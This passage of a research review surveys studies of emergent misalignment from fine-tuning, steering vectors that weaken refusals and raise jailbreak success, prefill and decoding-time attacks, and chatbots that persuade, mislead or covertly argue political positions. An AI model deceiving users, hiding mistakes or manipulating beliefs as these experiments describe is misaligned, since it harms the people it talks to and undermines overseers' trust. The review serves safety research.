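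The direction also worked on a second Qwen model, which had 336 larger adapters trained on reckless sports advice. That model gave misaligned answers 20.2 percent of the time, and removing the medical model's direction from it cut the rate to 4.5 percent. Different bad data seems to push the model toward much the same internal state, and Ed and Anna infer that this state existed before the fine-tuning.

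But the single rank-1 adapter's own vector $b$ hardly resembles the shared direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing the shared direction from that model's activations at every layer still cut misalignment by 98 percent. Ed and Anna suggest that $b$ contains the relevant direction along with a lot of noise, or that later layers turn different vectors into similar effects, and they found some evidence for both. Someone who searched an adapter file for the known direction could therefore find almost no match, even when the adapter makes the model misaligned.

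Removing the misaligned direction also does not always reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt steered a Qwen2.5 model away from that direction while fine-tuning its full weights on bad medical advice. They expected this to reduce misalignment, but the rate rose from about 24 to about 50 percent in three separate runs. Steering away from random directions did not raise it. Blocking the direction during training evidently has a different effect from removing it afterwards.

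In the same paper, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time when trained with small adapters and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. They propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn exactly when to write bad code, so it makes the model bad in general instead. The difference between the methods disappears when the training data is bad medical advice, where full fine-tuning also produces plenty of misalignment. They studied one family of models and ran some of the experiments only once.

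### The dispute over robustness

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the alternating sequence starting with safe advice. They used both a rank-1 adapter and a larger set of adapters, and tested the model throughout. Emergent misalignment appeared, as in earlier work.

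The recovery looked dramatic at first, because about 40 safe examples made the misaligned model behave well again. With the rank-1 adapter, it continued to behave well even when training returned to the risky data. A developer could easily conclude that a few safe examples both repair the model and protect it from becoming misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the two sets similar in length, the immunity disappeared, and they could misalign and repair the model repeatedly. The difference in length, which has nothing to do with values, had produced what looked like a lasting change in values. The researchers saw similar trends with medical advice.

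Rao and colleagues also failed to confirm an earlier report that an adapter's vectors turn sharply at the moment misalignment sets in. They saw one such turn, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and in later phases the vectors swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. A developer could not rely on a sharp turn during training as a warning of misalignment.

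Rao and colleagues' findings seriously challenge claims about how suddenly misalignment starts, how easily it can be cured and how long a cure lasts. They cast much less doubt on the existence of the effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced and say they do not deny. The findings also don't apply to Ed and Anna's removal experiment, which used a direction in the activations rather than the path of the adapter's vectors during training. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one kind of data, so their negative findings may be as specific to their setup as the positive ones they criticise.

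Other work supports the general complaint that surface features matter. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used no training and instead put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice in the prompt. When the advice appeared as examples of how to answer, 32 to 34 percent of the model's scored replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 1 percent when the same text appeared as documents.

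The choice of cut-off also matters, though perhaps less than expected. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a training method that reduced emergent misalignment. Raising the cut-off for a misaligned answer from 20 to 40 increased the average reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but at least 96 percent of runs showed a reduction at every cut-off. The direction of an effect within one study is more trustworthy than a comparison of numbers from different studies.

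### Large differences between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained LoRA adapters for eight open-weight models on thirteen kinds of data, 104 combinations in all, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the thirteen kinds of data, they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause the effect.

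Their susceptibility score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise:

$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$

A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent bad answers scores 0.5. On average across all the data, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and four smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored around 0.2. The two newest models scored lowest, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and model size made no clear difference.

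This experiment can't establish that newer models resist emergent misalignment. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapters reached only some of the parts that carry information between tokens, so they may have had limited ability to change its behavior. Gemma-4 had a low average but a large rise in deception, at 0.425. At the other end of the list, Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

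They also ran the standard eight-question test on the same adapters. It tracked the overall amount of misalignment well but did poorly at identifying the kind. For adapters trained on insecure code, the data that started this line of research, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18. A developer who relied on the eight questions would have passed those adapters.

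### Training a political position openly

Some researchers have trained models directly on political material. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, used LoRA to give three small open-weight models five positions in American politics, from progressive left to conservative right. The training data had thousands of examples for each position, mostly from politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills in Congress. They did the work on one 16-gigabyte graphics card.

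The adapters moved the models much further than instructions did. On the economic scale of a popular political quiz, which runs from −10 to 10, models instructed to adopt the progressive-left position scored 2.44 points from the centre, while models fine-tuned for it scored 7.38 points away. Adding the instruction to the fine-tuned models made little difference. Neighbouring positions were harder to tell apart. The right-wing and conservative-right models differed by 1.9 points on that scale, which was not statistically significant. In a simulation where the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, some landed close to the real politicians of their assigned position and others went further than those politicians did.

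Wachter and colleagues' openly trained models also ended up on opposite sides of the originals. Open training therefore gives fairly good control over the general direction of the shift, but less over the model's exact position. Anyone who reads the training data can see its purpose, which is a weakness for someone who wants to hide it. Graham and colleagues' economics and music datasets produced a less predictable result with far fewer examples, and a reviewer would have had little reason to object to most of those examples.

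Apart from the GPT models, which outsiders can't inspect, nearly all the models in these experiments had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems have. The researchers evaluated what the altered models wrote, mostly by having other models grade it. None tested whether reading the answers changed people's minds or behavior.

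## Experiments with steering vectors

Adding a vector to a model's activations for one purpose can change its behaviour in other ways, as fine-tuning can. In 2026 several teams measured these side effects, both for vectors that developers might use to improve a model and for a vector taken from a misaligned model. They also tried to make steering safer or to use it as a defence.

### Persona vectors

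A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Researchers find it by contrasting examples, as they do for a formality vector.

Developers mainly want persona vectors for monitoring and correction. If $v$ is the vector for malice, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the model's activations $h$ lie in that direction. A developer can compare this value before and after fine-tuning, and a rise is a sign that the new data taught the model more than the intended task. The developer can also use the vector to screen out suspicious examples before training, or subtract it from the activations while the model runs to suppress the trait. These uses all require the developer to know in advance which traits to look for.

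These directions form very early in pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 published pre-training snapshots of the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B. They found the first usable vectors after 0.22 percent of pre-training. Steering toward malice reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humour barely worked even at the end of pre-training.

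Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished model, even after its safety training. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pre-training. Training on human preferences made the model harder to steer toward malice and sycophancy, but the vectors remained usable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

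Safety training therefore seems to weaken these traits without removing the model's ability to express them, and anyone who can run the model with a steering vector can strengthen them again. The same stability also helps defenders, because a vector taken from a trusted early version of a model may still work as a monitor after later training.

### Useful vectors that weaken refusals

A steering vector can do harm even when it targets a harmless trait. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who adds a vector to make a product more useful, and an attacker who can send messages but can't see or change the vector. They tested two vectors on three models from 2023 and 2024, using 400 harmful requests. One vector made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a standard format for passing data between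 programs.

Both vectors had their intended effects but also made the models less safe. The JSON vector raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 61 to 74 percent on Llama-2-7B, but it also raised that model's attack success rate from 0 to 11.5 percent without any jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2 percent to zero and raised the attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent. Some loss of safety was predictable there, since the vector was meant to reduce refusals. The JSON result is better evidence that steering can weaken safety by accident, because the format of an answer has nothing to do with whether the model should give one.

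Steering also made automated jailbreaks more effective. One program that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request succeeded against the unsteered Llama-2-7B 77 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 88.75 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. The JSON vector also seemed to help two other attack programs, but Xiong and colleagues tried those on only 50 requests, and one program gained two successes and the other three.

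The likely explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, which is how Qi and colleagues explained its weakness. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the start of a reply. A model that would normally open with an apology instead opens with a curly bracket, then continues as if it had agreed to help. In a preliminary test, they reduced the damage by including harmful requests in the data they used to derive the vector.

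Even steering a model toward short answers can make attacks on it more successful. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B toward brevity and measured its attack success rate with no jailbreak and under six kinds of jailbreak. The average rose by 8 percentage points from 24.5 percent, but the effect varied greatly with the attack, with the success rate rising 26 points for one and falling 21 points for another.

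Siu and colleagues found that steering a model for one purpose had far larger side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering users or needlessly prolonging conversations, than on reasoning. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent on average.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to predict which vectors are dangerous. It started from the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the activations makes the model answer harmful ones. A vector for another trait may happen to point partly along this direction or partly against it.

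The experiments used vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to make things up, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. At each of seven strengths, from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive, the models responded to 100 harmful requests, first as written and then with two simple jailbreaks. One dictates how the reply should begin, and the other forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

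With a jailbreak, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. Without one, the change was usually less than 15 points. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems, or toward opposition to LGBTQ rights, made them refuse more harmful requests, but the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would have concluded that this vector made the models safer.

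Li and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between each vector $v$ and the refusal direction $r$, which is negative if they point in opposing ways. For each model they fitted a straight line:

$\text{change in attack success rate per unit of strength} = a + b\cos(v, r)$

With the jailbreak that dictates the opening, $b$ was about −193 for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B. If one vector's similarity to the refusal direction is 0.1 lower than another's, the line predicts that the first vector will raise the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength.

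The line explained at least 85 percent of the variance between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. With the other jailbreak, it explained at least 85 percent in every model except Gemma-7B, where it explained 64 percent. With no jailbreak, it reached 85 percent in only three models. Each line is based on just nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the relationship appeared in most tests and nearly always in the same direction.

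The lines were steeper for larger models, and Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more sensitive to steering. Their averages fit this conclusion less consistently. With the jailbreak that dictates the opening, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed by 20.6 points on average, more than the 12.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Reversing the sign of a vector doesn't reliably make it safe. It roughly reversed the effect on safety in these six models, but in Li and Kasneci's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction made the model easier to jailbreak. At the strongest settings, one automated attack gained 24 points from negative steering and 30 from positive steering.

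### The 42 percent figure

An illustration in Li and colleagues' paper gives Qwen2.5-14B an attack success rate of 4 percent normally, 42 percent when steered toward self-awareness, and 80 percent when steered and jailbroken. The 42 percent figure needs some caution. It is supposed to come from steering alone, a rise of 38 points, but according to the paper's text such changes are typically less than 15 points.

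Both statements can be true if this case is exceptional. But the average change for that model without a jailbreak, across all traits and strengths, was only 3.3 points. When Li and Kasneci later tested the same model and trait with a different judge, the strongest steering raised the attack success rate by 8.1 points.

Steering alone can produce a jump this large in other models. Li and Kasneci recorded a rise of 43.7 points when they steered Llama-3.1-8B strongly toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans). The 42 percent figure may be a real outlier or a mistake, but either way it is a poor guide to what steering usually does without a jailbreak.

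### Correcting a vector

If overlap with the refusal direction makes a steering vector dangerous, removing the overlap should make it safer. Li and colleagues tested this by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction. In most models, this reduced the vector's effect on the attack success rate by only about 15 to 25 percent. For Qwen2.5-14B under one jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

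The overlap predicts the harm well but seems to directly cause only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that opposes one may oppose the others too. Later layers may also recreate the component they removed.

Li and Kasneci got much better results by using an optimisation procedure to find the direction to remove. The procedure searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one, while preserving the vector's intended effect and not adding refusals of harmless requests. They tested the method on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three traits, direct requests and six jailbreaks.

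| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors also held up against three automated attacks that were not used in the optimisation. On the Qwen models, steering with them was slightly safer than not steering. Some individual results were weaker than the averages. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama strongly toward corrigibility with the corrected vector, one jailbreak's success rate was still 12.5 points higher than on the unsteered model, compared with 47.2 points higher with the original vector.

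On Qwen2.5-14B, steering toward a trait with the corrected vectors kept only about three-quarters of its intended effect, although the other two models showed no loss on average. Llama refused harmless requests that sound dangerous up to about 4 percentage points more often than with the original vectors. Each correction also had to be optimised separately, which took 90 to 120 minutes on a data-centre processor. Li and Kasneci tried averaging the directions they had learned for the three traits and removing the result from a sycophancy vector. The vector still raised the attack success rate by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 before. A correction learned for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

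The limits on side effects are essential. Without them, the optimisation lowered Llama's attack success rate to slightly below normal, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was about 50 percentage points higher. The model also lost the trait the vector was supposed to strengthen.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

All the vectors described so far came from contrasting traits or instructions. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead derived theirs from a misaligned model. They compared Qwen3.5-27B's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, then added the average difference to the original model's activations.

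The steered model gave coherent, harmful answers to 23 percent of 313 harmful requests on subjects such as disinformation and illegal goods. The fine-tuned model did so 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. On a second set of 300 requests, the rates were 35, 29 and 0 percent. Steering also increased harmful answers in all five other models, to between 11 and 58 percent on the first set. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also increased harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B.

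As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Adding it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the replies were coherent. This makes the earlier result more convincing, because not every fine-tuned model yields a vector that causes harmful answers.

Cao and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but their tests don't establish that it is the same effect Betley and colleagues found, in which models gave hostile answers to ordinary questions. Cao and colleagues sent openly harmful requests and counted how many the model answered. Their results are good evidence that a vector derived from a narrow task can weaken refusals on many subjects, but weaker evidence that it gives the model a harmful disposition.

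Cao and colleagues also conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning from which the vector was derived. The difference was large in some models. With Qwen2.5-32B, steering produced harmful answers to 58 percent of the first set, compared with 22 percent for fine-tuning. But they amplified the vector well beyond the average shift that fine-tuning had caused, so they did not compare the two methods at equal strength. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference on the first set was less than four points. That may mean nothing, because what appears to be the same steering set-up scores 23 percent in one table and 34 percent in another.

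The steered models' harmful answers contained less out-of-place code than the fine-tuned models' answers, so a user would have fewer clues that something had gone wrong. For Qwen3.5-27B on the first set, a judge scored the amount of such code at 11 out of 100 for the steered model and 40 for the fine-tuned model.

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more harmful answers. Cao and colleagues tried five strengths on Qwen3.5-27B. The share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.3 percent at the weakest strength to 37 percent in the middle, then fell to zero at the strongest. At that strength, only 4 of the model's 313 replies were coherent enough to count, and some were little more than formatting marks. Someone testing the model's safety without checking coherence could wrongly conclude that it had become safe again.

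Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether such effects spread. According to Cao and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effects of their vectors stayed mostly within one domain. That same year, Dunefsky and Cohan found that a vector for writing vulnerable code also made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The origin of the vectors may explain much of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues used random directions and features that a separate network had picked out of the model's activations. Such a direction is unlikely to contain everything that changes when a model learns to behave badly. Cao and colleagues' vector records the average change caused by training that was already known to have broad effects, so the vector's own broad effects are less surprising. The secure-code control supports this explanation, but nobody in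 these studies compared both kinds of vector on the same models and questions, so differences between the tests could also be responsible.

### Steering as a live defence

Steering vectors might also correct bad behaviour while a model is running. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than the others in this section. They instructed the model to hide its mistakes from users, then steered it toward honesty.

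The simplest version adds the same vector to every token's activations. They also developed two selective versions that first take the reading $v \cdot h$, where $v$ is the honesty direction with length one. If the reading is above a threshold, they leave the token alone. If it is below, one version replaces the activation with

$h' = h + (s - v \cdot h)\,v$

which moves the reading to a chosen target $s$. The other version reflects the reading across the threshold. With a threshold of zero, a reading of −3 would become 3 and a reading of −0.1 would become 0.1, so tokens that are only slightly off barely change.

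On a standard test of whether models lie under pressure, the two selective versions raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 percent to 81.2 and 75.5 percent. Herbster and colleagues also tested them in a game where some players must deceive the others. When only the deceivers were steered toward honesty, the honest side's win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 and 80 percent. An automated investigator also used steering to question models that had hidden behaviours and would not admit to them. It uncovered about 80 to 90 percent of those behaviours, compared with about 40 percent for an earlier honesty-steering tool.

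The defence also worked on a model that fine-tuning had already damaged. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent, and selective steering raised it to 79.4 or 74.6 percent. Herbster and colleagues had taken the honesty vector from the original model, so a developer could prepare the defence before any damage occurs. But the steered scores were well above the original model's, which suggests that steering pushes the model toward honesty in general rather than precisely reversing the damage. Emergent misalignment also changes more than a model's honesty.

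The side effects depended on the version. Adding the same vector everywhere lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. The version that reflects readings did best on both general ability and repetition. The version with a fixed target also weakened Llama's general ability when used for honesty, because the readings for much ordinary text fell near or below the threshold, so the software applied corrections to text that didn't need them.

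Herbster and colleagues have not tested the method on refusals, so their honesty vector could have the same kind of side effect as the JSON and brevity vectors. The defence also needs access to the model's activations, so a company can run it on its own servers, but a customer who can only send messages to a closed model can't add it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the defence out.

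## Experiments that steer output as it is generated, and their effect on people

Researchers have used decoding-time modules both to undo safety training and to reinforce it. They have also tested one on many people to see whether a chatbot that selects its replies can persuade more of them.

### Attacks and defences during generation

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, reversed the effect of safety training as models generated text, without any further training. Their method gave the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 test subsets. They used small models from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a replication on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well the attack would work now.

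Newer models have related weaknesses. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefill attacks, a different way to steer output during generation, drew harmful answers from every open-weight model tested, often more than 95 percent of the time. Developers may not be looking for such problems before release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

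Methods of this kind can also protect a model. A defence that Bach and colleagues published in November 2025 cut one attack's success rate from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, though this was a mild version of the attack that supplied only four tokens of a harmful reply. The defended model also did worse on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, scoring 48.6 instead of 53.3. The defence needs much more computation, because a second full model has to run alongside the first for every token. Bach and colleagues thought this would limit its use, so they then built a similar correction into the model's training.

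Using a smaller model to steer a larger one reduces the computation needed. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) used a one-billion-parameter Llama model to guide an eight-billion-parameter one. The larger model became nearly as safe as one retrained to resist the same kinds of attack, and it lost little of its usefulness.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) applied a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training them to reason had made them easier to attack. A scorer rated the safety of the reasoning as the model wrote it, and the method intervened only when the score fell below a threshold. This made the models much safer with little loss of ability.

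*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, warns that attackers can use protective methods like these to produce harmful output, and that security research has often overlooked decoding. A scorer can rank replies by how persuasive they are instead of how safe they are.

### A scorer that selects persuasive replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a scorer for persuasion and tested it on people. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues in areas such as housing, taxation and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The effect size is the difference, in points, between their final ratings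 and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The researchers made the scorer by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the scorer picked the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N selection. As an alternative, the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

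The researchers tried both methods on two open-weight Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The scorer added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The scorer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Their experiment only partly supports this. The small model wrote the replies, but its gain came from having a version of GPT-4o score and choose between them, rather than from a small module. Training this scorer took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and they did not test a small scorer. An adapter could store the result of fine-tuning in a file that is easy to share,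 but fine-tuning hardly helped.

The scorer also had a smaller effect with closed models, adding nothing in one experiment and 0.80 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar to give the scorer much choice.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The table gives changes in percentage points, and its rows come from different models and comparisons, so small differences between them mean little.

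| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer (open-weight models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

An instruction in the prompt increased persuasion about as much as the scorer did, at almost no cost. The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o, which the researchers had no part in. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore get further by choosing the right model and prompt than by building a module. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average.

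The amount of information seems to explain much of the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points. But the scorer added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points, so it was presumably also selecting for something else.

False claims were probably a by-product of generating more things to say. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. Fine-tuning improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness.

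Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective choices of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. In a follow-up one month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

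### Conspiracy theories and missing safeguards

A chatbot can find true arguments for either side of most policy questions, but far fewer for a conspiracy theory than against it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91 percent of the theories false.

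The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that further training had stripped of nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when this version argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The differences between the two versions were not statistically significant, but Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so this was not a randomised comparison.

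Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model already complied. Both versions tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where they had been told to. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused. Removing safeguards should matter much more in a model that refuses like this, and if the model is open-weight, a steering module might be enough to remove them.

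An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the standard model's effect from 11.9 to about 4.6 points and its share of plainly false claims from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra falsehoods didn't help persuade people. The results probably differ because of the subject. A chatbot can argue for a housing policy without making anything up, but it will struggle to make an honest case that the moon landing was fake. The instruction is a weak defence against deliberate misuse, since whoever runs the chatbot can leave it out.

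At the end of the first experiment, another conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, and participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never get such a correction. They may not look for one either, because participants trusted AI more after the misleading conversations than before.

### A steering vector tested on users

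In those experiments, a prompt told the chatbot what to argue for. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead gave people a model whose character came from a steering vector. The vector controlled how much Llama-3.1-70B used humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs of interest to build a relationship with the user. At a strength of +1 the model was warm and sociable, and at −1 it was cold and formal. A separate test with 297 people found that this behaviour changed steadily with the vector's strength and that the text did not become noticeably less coherent.

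The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or public policy. The results below compare everyone who had a warm version with everyone who had a cold one, on 100-point scales. Differences from the unsteered model would generally be smaller.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
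|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Users became more attached to the warm versions even as they enjoyed them less. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. A month with the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

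Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at about half the full steering strength, and full strength seemed to put people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model steered at a strength of 0.28. A module could therefore affect users a good deal without making the model seem strange.

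The trial is good evidence that a small module can change how people feel about a chatbot and what they believe about AI. It is weaker evidence about harmful values, because it tested warmth rather than extremism or deceit, and most of the measures relied on people's reports of their own feelings.

### Open argument and quiet bias

Newer models have become very persuasive in short conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions about 5 points more than these experts did and got people to give more real money to charity.

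A politically slanted steering module would usually be less overt. It would affect answers when a relevant subject came up, as fine-tuning did in Graham and colleagues' models, without starting a debate. The closest test of this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

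Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

This seems right for a bias on one policy, which most people rarely discuss with a chatbot, but it may not hold for a trait that shows in every reply. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmth was present whatever the subject, and users' beliefs about AI changed over four weeks, although a single conversation had no detectable effect on those beliefs a month later. Broad hostility or dishonesty might be more like warmth in this respect than like an opinion on economic policy. A 1-point shift can still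 matter, because a popular chatbot has many millions of users and some votes are close.

There is little sign so far of large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuaded people as powerfully in ordinary life as it does in studies, the effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment, but adds that such cases don't show how effective the influence is.

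Recruitment also depends on whether AI can strengthen people's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as immigration and housing. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. Costello and colleagues increased belief in conspiracy theories, but among people who had started out unsure. This evidence suggests that a hostile chatbot would be more likely to persuade undecided people than to strengthen existing convictions, though neither team tried to radicalise anyone.

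Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do offers some protection. Before the conversation, participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) saw a notice that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 issues tested, while a simple label did little. A steering module would make this kind of disclosure harder, because the slant would be in a list of numbers and there would be no written instructions to show.

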